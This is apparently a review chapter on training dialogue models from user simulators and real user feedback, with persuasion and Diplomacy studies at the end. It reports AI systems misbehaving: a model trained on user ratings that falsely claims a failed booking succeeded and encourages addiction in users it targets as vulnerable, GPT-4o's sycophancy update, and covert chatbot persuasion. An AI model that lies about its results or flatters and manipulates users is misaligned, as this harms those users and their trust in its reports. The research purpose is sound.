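In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls. Each person had a private value for every item, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a model to imitate these negotiations, then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy of it by having it negotiate with the original. They kept the original fixed because the two models drifted away from human language when both kept learning. They also tested a planning method, in which the model simulated how the negotiation might continue after each of ten possible messages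 and sent the most promising one.

| Agent | Score against the simulated partner (out of 10) | Score against people | Share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score against the simulator by 1.7 points but lowered it against people by 0.4. The trained agent often kept rephrasing the same demand. The simulated partner tended to give in, but people often walked away, even though this left them with nothing. Planning on its own helped with people. When Lewis and colleagues combined planning with reinforcement learning, the agent scored more than its human opponents, who averaged 4.2, but slightly less than the plain imitator had.

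The agents also often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the human negotiations, messages that began this way usually came at the end. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the models therefore used these words to get an offer accepted. This repeats the refund error, because people had written "deal" after deciding to accept.

Modern simulated users are far more fluent but still too easy to deal with. In the τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues compared the 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers. A service agent built on GPT-5.2 succeeded with 63.6% of the people and with up to 77.8% of the simulated customers. Of the real customers' messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once, so the agent rarely had to ask. More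 capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how such differences affect a model in training. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, and the other was the same model trained further to imitate what users wrote in WildChat, the collection of human-model conversations. Then 283 people worked on pieces of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the reply they preferred at each turn.

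People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though its score in practice conversations with that model had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time. Language models scored the practice conversations, so the scores could be inflated, but the same models scored both assistants.

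In automatic tests, Suh and colleagues got better assistants when they gave the role-playing model real opening messages and varied personalities, but the WildChat simulator still produced better ones. Using a larger model for the WildChat simulator improved the results significantly, but using a larger role-playing model did not. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

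Imitating users' messages also has limits. The four specialised simulators tested by Zhou and colleagues did worse overall than most general models, and some occasionally introduced themselves as the service agent. Suh and colleagues had more success, perhaps because continuing an ordinary chat is a different task from following a detailed customer role.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to build a user simulator that was both realistic and able to play a role. They started with human conversations, then added data in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach the simulator 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify a request. The simulator, which has 9 billion parameters, scored 94.0 out of 100 for agreement with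 human behaviour on one test, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models.

On τ-bench, Phan and colleagues report that an agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading general models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when real people did. With specially trained simulators, including theirs, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of the human figure. The agent in this comparison used GPT-5.5, but the human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from that study, some of the apparent gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers.

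Agents that practised with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5. They did better with each of nine other simulators, so they hadn't just learned the quirks of MIMESIS. But Phan and colleagues didn't test these agents with people, and all nine simulators could be unrealistic in the same ways.

When the goal is selling or persuading, a simulator also has to resist pressure. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simulated customers against agents that used tricks such as false urgency. On their measure of vulnerability to manipulation, where lower is better, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 86.4, or 31.4 when it reasoned before replying. A larger simulator that they had trained to recognise such tricks scored 4.5. A simulator that gives in too easily rewards manipulation. But real people sometimes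 fall for these tricks, so a simulated customer that almost never does may also be unrealistic.

Simulators also become less reliable as the assistant improves. A simulator learns how people responded to the replies in its data, but training gradually changes the assistant's replies. Suh and colleagues propose starting practice conversations from real ones, simulating only a few turns at a time, and retraining the simulator as the assistant changes.

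## Learning from users' reactions to the model's own replies

A company with a model in service can learn from real users' daily reactions instead of simulating users. Logs of these conversations fall between the two approaches that Levine contrasted. As in RLHF, a model writes the replies, so the logs show the mistakes that models make. As in logs of support conversations, the signal is what a person did next, so the developer doesn't need to hire judges. Hidden causes are also less of a danger than in support logs.

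But users seldom give a clear verdict, so methods for learning from these logs differ mainly in how they turn reactions into training data.

### Rewarding laughter and good moods

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put more than 40 small dialogue models online for people to chat with. After removing profanity and invalid messages, they had 45,179 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply.

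The researchers designed 30 possible rewards. Some measured the user's reaction, such as laughter or positive sentiment, and others measured the model's own behaviour, such as whether it asked a question. Users could vote replies up or down, and the researchers kept the eight rewards that best matched those votes. Conversation length was not among the eight, although *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) had proposed it as a sign of engagement.

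The researchers then trained new models on the log with Q-learning and took two precautions against overestimating the value of replies. They penalised drift from a pretrained language model, as RLHF does. They also ran the value network several times with random parts switched off and used the lowest estimate. Without the drift penalty, a model rewarded for asking questions produced little except questions, including nonsensical ones such as "where did you say to me?"

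Finally, 80 people chatted with the models and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fluency and empathy.

| Model | Total rating (out of 35) | Positive reactions from users (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning without the drift penalty | 8.7 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with the drift penalty | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| A softer form of Q-learning with the drift penalty | 11.3 | 0.25 |

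The penalty clearly helped, and the models trained with it drew more laughter and warmth than the starting language model, but people rated them lower overall. Jaques and colleagues suggest that, with so little data, the models kept to a narrow range of remarks that people had liked before and became repetitive. When they trained models on one reward at a time, the one rewarded for avoiding repetition was rated highest, at 15.5, but no higher than the starting model. Training directly on votes worked less well because users didn't vote often enough.

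### What users write next

Later researchers could use WildChat, a much larger dataset of over a million conversations between the public and ChatGPT. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages into five types.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
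| Retry with feedback | 26.51% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. Satisfied users probably move on or leave, so long conversations tend to be ones where something went wrong. Retries with feedback averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, found less feedback in the same collection. They had a language model label 10,000 follow-up messages, and it classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Jin and colleagues classed 36% of messages after the first as retries with feedback. The figures probably differ because Jin and colleagues also counted users who merely refined or clarified a request. Both groups found very little praise, so a model that learns from such logs has to learn mostly from complaints.

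### Rewriting the reply after a complaint

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. Its main variant turns each complaint into a preference pair:

1. A language model finds a message in which the user tries again and gives feedback, for example by asking for statistics.
2. The model in training revises its earlier reply to take account of the feedback.
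3. The revised reply becomes the preferred one of the pair, and the original becomes the rejected one.
4. A reward model scores both, and the researchers discard the pair if the revision scores lower. A second filter removes other poor examples.
5. The model learns from the remaining pairs by direct preference optimization.

The model also summarises each user's past conversations in a short description, called a *persona*, which is added to the prompt during training. The model can then learn different things from the same complaint, depending on whether the user likes long technical answers.

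A second variant covers requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 replies, and an existing reward model scores them based on the user's persona. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form a pair. This variant uses the user's history but no reaction to either reply in the pair.

The researchers did not want to train on ChatGPT's output, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training, write new replies. The complaints in the training data are therefore responses to ChatGPT's replies, which are no longer there. If a user complained that ChatGPT had left out statistics, and Llama's new reply included some, the complaint would no longer fit.

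They used the language model o3 to judge the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's reply to ChatGPT's original.

| Training | Fit to the user | Following the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| New replies written without the complaint | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Revisions guided by the complaint | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
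| Reward model with personas | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Ten people who compared replies themselves preferred both variants to the untrained model, one 72.6% of the time and the other 74.0%.

The second row is the most informative comparison. These models went through the same procedure, except that the new reply was a fresh attempt made without seeing the complaint. Training on fresh attempts alone produced about 70% of the overall gain. Complaints made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions. The untrained model scored 20.9%, the model trained on fresh attempts 34.7%, and the model trained on guided revisions 35.2%. So the content of complaints helped mainly in conversations similar to the ones they came from. The second variant scored 77.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 77.0% using the same reward model without personas.

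Filtering mattered even more. Guided revisions improved the score on users' conversations by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. RLHI therefore still depends on a standard reward model to select which reactions to learn from. Learning from pairs also worked better than imitating the preferred replies alone, and data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount of data from 10.

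Jin and colleagues had no real conversations about mathematics, so they simulated the users. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions in which human annotators had already marked the faulty step, and the simulated user wrote that this step seemed incomplete or wrong. After training on the revisions, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. A user can therefore teach a model something by pointing to a mistake without knowing how to correct it. But the simulated users always pointed to the faulty step, which real users often couldn't do.

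### Comparing a reply with and without hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, observe that a model can usually correct itself once it has the user's complaint. They train the model to respond from the start as it would have if it had already been given the complaint. This method, a form of *self-distillation*, uses no rewriting, reward model or labels.

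Let *x* be the conversation so far, *y* the model's reply and *o* the user's next message. The researchers add *o* to the prompt, with an instruction to treat it as a future message and use it as guidance. They don't ask for a new reply. Instead, they calculate two probabilities for each token of the old reply, both given the tokens before it. The first, $p_i$, is the ordinary probability of token *i* after the conversation *x*. The second, $q_i$, is its probability when the prompt also contains *o*. They compare the two by taking the logarithm of their ratio:

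$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Training uses $A_i$ as the advantage of token *i*, so the token becomes more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model answers "YES" but then adds that water is wet, and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." If the model could see this objection before replying, it would be much less likely to continue after "YES". If the probability of the comma after "YES" fell from 0.6 to 0.05, for instance, the comma's advantage would be log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. The probability of "YES" itself would fall little or not at all. A thumbs-down on the whole reply could not separate the correct answer from the unwanted explanation.

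The model must be told to use the message as guidance. If it instead treated the objection as evidence about which reply the user had received, Bayes' rule would make the long answer more probable, because long answers tend to provoke this objection. Training would then reinforce the mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method raises the user's hidden reward, but only under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model interprets their messages.

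Their main experiment used WildFeedback, the part of WildChat in which users showed signs of dissatisfaction or asked for changes. It contains about 20,000 conversations. The 14,000 with at least one follow-up gave about 50,000 examples of a reply and the user's reaction to it.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
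| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The larger model improved on every test. The smaller one gained most on general requests but got worse at mathematics and coding. The researchers suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. Two versions of a third model, Olmo 3 7B, gained less than 2 points on any test, and one did not improve on either part of ArenaHard-v2. When the researchers replaced WildFeedback with a random sample of WildChat, Qwen3-8B still improved on the first two tests, but its score for mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

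GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged replies in this experiment, so the Qwen models learned from reactions to other models' mistakes. When Qwen3-4B simply imitated the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9, so the Qwen models' gains did not come from copying GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on simulated users' reactions to the models' own replies. In one test, Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual summaries, and it also judged the results. After 50 exchanges, it preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Unrelated follow-ups had little effect. For example, when a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 × 4, the training signal was close to zero.

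RLHI and self-distillation both learn from one reaction to one reply. Unlike value learning, they don't estimate how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, so they can't credit an opening question for a repair several turns later.

### Complaints that mislead

Users sometimes praise behaviour a developer doesn't want. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising models for not refusing improper requests. Some were trying to get round a model's safety training and used praise to encourage the model. A developer who rewarded every reply that drew thanks would also reinforce compliance with such requests.

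Peng and colleagues had the opposite problem, because users complained when a model correctly refused a request. They trained a reward model on WildChat without any preference pairs. A language model rated the user's satisfaction in each follow-up on a five-level scale, and the researchers dropped the neutral level, which left about 186,000 examples. The reward model learned to predict the level from the conversation and the reply.

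Of these 186,000 labels, 572 wrongly counted against a justified refusal. Correcting them raised the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on requests where it should prefer a refusal, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer. The correction therefore shifted the reward model from too permissive to too strict.

The 8-billion-parameter version was otherwise competitive with reward models trained on people's comparisons. On a test with misleadingly stylish wrong answers, it scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, well below the best conventional score of 95.1%. Peng and colleagues think the model resists superficial style because users object to long answers that turn out to be wrong.

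Training on users' complaints, even fair ones, can make a model worse at some requests. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write better versions of replies that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models to imitate them. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86 for one model and from 5.77 to 6.32 for another. But it lowered scores on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 28.0 to 23.4 and from 51.7 to 31.8, possibly because models trained this way learn to guess at unstated wishes, which does harm when the request already states everything.

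In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a more basic difficulty, which is that the most valuable complaints are the hardest to recognise. A complaint that agrees with the model's own assessment of its reply is probably sound but adds little. One that differs greatly may contain knowledge the model lacks or may be the user's mistake, and the model can't distinguish the two.

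Their system, UNO, groups similar requests and complaints and measures this difference for each group. If the difference is small, UNO trains an add-on to the model to answer such requests directly. If it is large, or if the add-on fails a check, UNO trains a critic to predict what users would complain about. The model then writes a draft and revises it using the predicted complaint, so a bad complaint can spoil one revision but doesn't change the model itself.

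Wang and colleagues tested two models on four types of task, using logs in which simulated users reacted to each model's own replies. Ordinary preference training on these logs and imitating the improved replies each made the models worse in five of the eight cases. UNO improved the models in all eight. It also did best on real WildChat conversations, though the judge in that test was Peng and colleagues' reward model, which was itself trained on WildChat users' reactions.

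### Learning from the code that users keep

The strongest evidence from a deployed product comes from programming, where users often fix a model's output themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trains the code completion in its CodeBuddy assistant. More than 10,000 of the company's developers used it each day, averaging 273 completion requests each.

When the assistant suggests code at some point in a file, Echo records the text before and after that point. It then follows the user's edits until the user moves elsewhere or changes the surrounding text. Whatever is now between the recorded passages becomes the target, whether the user accepted the suggestion, corrected it or wrote something else. A second language model shortens the target to the length of a useful suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The assistant then learns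 to produce the target from the original context.

This is imitation, but of replies that users wrote in the situations where the assistant needed them. Training on 50,000 such examples, with repeated changes to the procedure over five months, raised the share of suggestions users accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%, and from 25.0% to 37.6% among users outside the company. Part of the training taught the assistant when to suggest nothing, which could raise the acceptance rate by itself. But the assistant's share of the code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company, so the gain did not come only from making fewer suggestions.

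Dong and colleagues warn that a user's final code may be a quick fix rather than a good solution. As the assistant improves, more of the edits it learns from may be worse than what it would have written.

Developers who train on conversations also have to consider what users agreed to. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs, but someone who uses a chatbot for work or personal advice may not expect it to learn from what they write. Liu and colleagues warn that training on dialogues could leak private information. Dong and colleagues call for rigorously removing identifying details, which in their case also protects the employer's code. Personalisation needs even more care because an RLHI persona summarises a person's tastes and habits over many conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that learning from users requires transparency, consent and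 rules for handling the data. A user's consent doesn't cover the colleagues, relatives or patients they describe.

### When users reward the wrong thing

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a large-scale example of what can go wrong with users' ratings. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

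OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It did not report a test that isolated the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

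A small change in the balance between rewards can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, and the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70.

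The checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of rating OpenAI had used in training, so it was poorly suited to finding replies that people liked too much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the quantitative results instead. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

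Rewarding continued conversation has similar risks. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), a chatbot optimised for getting another reply from the user wrote more controversial messages than any other version, possibly because provocation gets replies. A signal that combined the joy and length of the user's next message cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

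In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings, to test what it might learn to do for a good rating. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users with problems such as addiction gave good ratings to replies that encouraged their behavior, and the model learned to encourage it.

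The researchers then had only 2% of the users in the second setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the model was not told that these users were gullible.

Paid raters are harder to target than users, because a user's own messages can reveal what will work on that user, while the model usually has no information about which rater will judge a particular reply. The model can still learn to make errors that raters in general miss, as Wen and colleagues showed.

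Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. In the second setting, harmful encouragement declined little even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Another language model could find and remove many harmful conversations, but this filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, for example, the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change, even when all the simulated users in training had rewarded harmful replies.

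Williams and colleagues simulated the vulnerable users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such replies. It does show that a model can learn to give them even when very few users reward them. The GPT-4o update also makes it hard to dismiss their basic assumption that some users give good ratings to replies that are bad for them.

### What the next message can reveal

A user's follow-up message is good evidence about anything the user can check. Users notice at once if a reply ignores an instruction or has the wrong tone. A programmer who runs the model's code and pastes in the error message is reporting what happened, which is the kind of grounded reward that Silver and Sutton recommend. But many follow-ups are written before the user has tried anything. These have the same weakness as a contractor's judgement because they are based only on reading the reply, although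 the user at least knows what they wanted.

The user's next message contains no sign of an error the user never notices, or of harm that appears months later. If a model tells the customer with the faulty laptop to switch off the laptop's security software, and the connection then works, the customer will probably say thanks, even though the laptop is now less secure.

Training on complaints can make errors that users don't notice more common. Suppose a model can write a certain kind of program in two ways. The first fails 20% of the time, always with an error message. The second fails 30% of the time, but in two-thirds of those cases the program runs normally and gives a wrong result that the user doesn't notice. If users complain about every failure they notice, the first draws complaints 20% of the time and the second only 10%. A model trained to avoid complaints will learn to use the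 second, although it fails more often. Collecting complaints from more users would not correct this, but a developer could find the hidden failures by testing a sample of the programs.

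## Whether models now outperform people in conversation

Users sometimes thank a model for a wrong answer, so their reactions can't show whether it did better than a person would have. Persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can ask people for their opinion, randomly assign them to talk with a model or a person, and ask again afterwards. The meaning of a win by the model still depends on whether it beat average people, professionals or the best persuaders available, and on how its developers had trained it.

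### Models against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

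The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best in most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies that everyone argued about, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Another group came from the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers who had competed in a persuasion tournament.

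| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers (132) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best crowd workers from the tournament (87) | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

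The researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the models averaged 13.9.

Debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that let them talk to the model that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the 1-point rise in their persuasiveness was within the margin of error.

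Limiting the models' length and speed had a much larger effect. They normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The models therefore beat the best individuals in the experiment because they could supply far more material in 15 minutes. At human speed, the models only matched those individuals. A team of debaters pasting in prepared answers might have done better than one debater typing, but the researchers had disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations.

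In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. The model's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to act than at changing their opinions.

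The canvassers had to type, and the experiment didn't test whether they would have done better face to face. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a later donation decision.

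The persuaders were general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed them but didn't train them further in persuasion. The developers had already trained them on some mixture of web text, demonstrations, preference judgements and, in the newer models, rewards that a program can check. The experiments varied none of these, so they can't show which was responsible for the win.

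### What training on measured opinion change added

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the same group (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) varied how the models were trained. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and measured their opinions before and after.

The researchers used the resulting log in two ways to improve two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The first was filtered imitation, training the models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. For the second, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change.

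The researchers call this predictor a reward model, but it learned from measured results instead of preference judgements. It serves as a value function, and choosing the best of 12 replies is a one-step method. This is close to what Levine proposed, though the log came from people talking with models.

The table compares these methods with other changes the researchers measured. The last column shows the change in the share of the models' claims that were rated accurate in fact-checking.

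| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining compute, with the same later training | +1.8 points | Improved |
| Imitating the most persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted opinion change | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
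| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |

Imitating successes added almost nothing, as in the example of the two support workers, but learning what led to success raised the smaller Llama model from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o from August 2024. Across the commercial models, however, the same procedure added only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies vary less, so the predictor has less to choose from.

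A one-line instruction worked as well as the outcome-trained predictor did for Llama. The researchers had tested eight instructions, including ones to tell stories or appeal to the listener's values. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, so they used that instruction against the debaters. Measured opinion change therefore contributed to the 2026 result through the researchers' choice of instruction, not through training.

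The researchers believe the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in post-training, so pretraining can't easily explain the 3.5-point difference between them. But OpenAI hasn't published enough about what changed to show whether preferences, users' ratings or something else produced the difference.

### Getting people to take part

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for their time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues without being asked. The study gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A control group used only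 the ordinary chatbot.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The topic may seldom have come up, so the small covert effect doesn't show that people resist such arguments when they meet them. But it does suggest that even a very persuasive model can have little influence if it has to wait for a chance to raise the subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

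Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections had the same problem. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at one political firm said that over 3 million text messages had led to about 35,000 conversations with voters, or roughly 1.2 per 100 messages. If each message went to a different voter and each conversation moved opinion by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average effect across all recipients would be about 0.15 points.

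*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and finds no sign of effective AI persuasion in elections or on social media. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about conversation, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and viewers can't converse with an advertisement. The low response to campaign chatbots is more relevant, because a canvasser has to get people to listen before making an argument, and the experiments didn't test that.

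Models can be more persuasive than political advertisements when people are paying attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive overall, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Planning and talking in Diplomacy

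In the board game Diplomacy, conversation is only a means to winning. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Meta's CICERO, which learned to talk and to plan from different sources.

Its language came from imitation. Meta trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on messages from about 40,000 games between people. Its plans came from a separate process:

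1. A model that imitates human players predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversation.
2. A planning algorithm looks for moves that would do better against those predictions. It relies on a value function that CICERO learned by reinforcement learning, through games against itself.
3. The language model writes a message that fits the moves CICERO plans to make and those it wants the other player to make.
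4. Filters remove messages that make no sense or would weaken CICERO's position.

The planning algorithm also penalises moves that people are unlikely to make, much as RLHF penalises drift from the reference model. Without a penalty like this, an agent that practises only against itself can settle on conventions that human partners don't share.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It scored 25.8% on average, while they averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. These results put it well above the league's average player, but they don't show that it could beat the world's best players.

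CICERO's higher score does not mean that it was a better negotiator than its human opponents. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues studied about two dozen games between CICERO and people and found that it won through strategy but was still weak at persuasion and deception. Reinforcement learning gave it better plans than most of its opponents had, and the language it learned by imitation was good enough to find partners for those plans.

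### Medical consultations

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Its conversations have the kind of goal Levine had in mind, since a good question can be more useful than an early answer. Google trained AMIE partly on recorded consultations, but Tu, Palepu and colleagues, who introduced the system in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), judged them insufficient. The transcripts covered too few of the conditions and situations a doctor may meet. They were also noisy, because people interrupt each other, joke, use slang and refer to things that the transcript doesn't explain.

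Google therefore generated most of the variety by simulation, with AI systems playing both patient and doctor, as NDTV's *Google AI Medical Assistant Shows Doctor-Level Diagnostic Reasoning* also describes. After a simulated consultation, a language model acting as critic commented on the doctor's replies, and AMIE tried again. Google added the improved conversations to the training data for the next version of AMIE, which learned by imitating them. Like hindsight regeneration, this produces replies that nobody in the original log gave. The critic's input included no record of whether any real patient got better.

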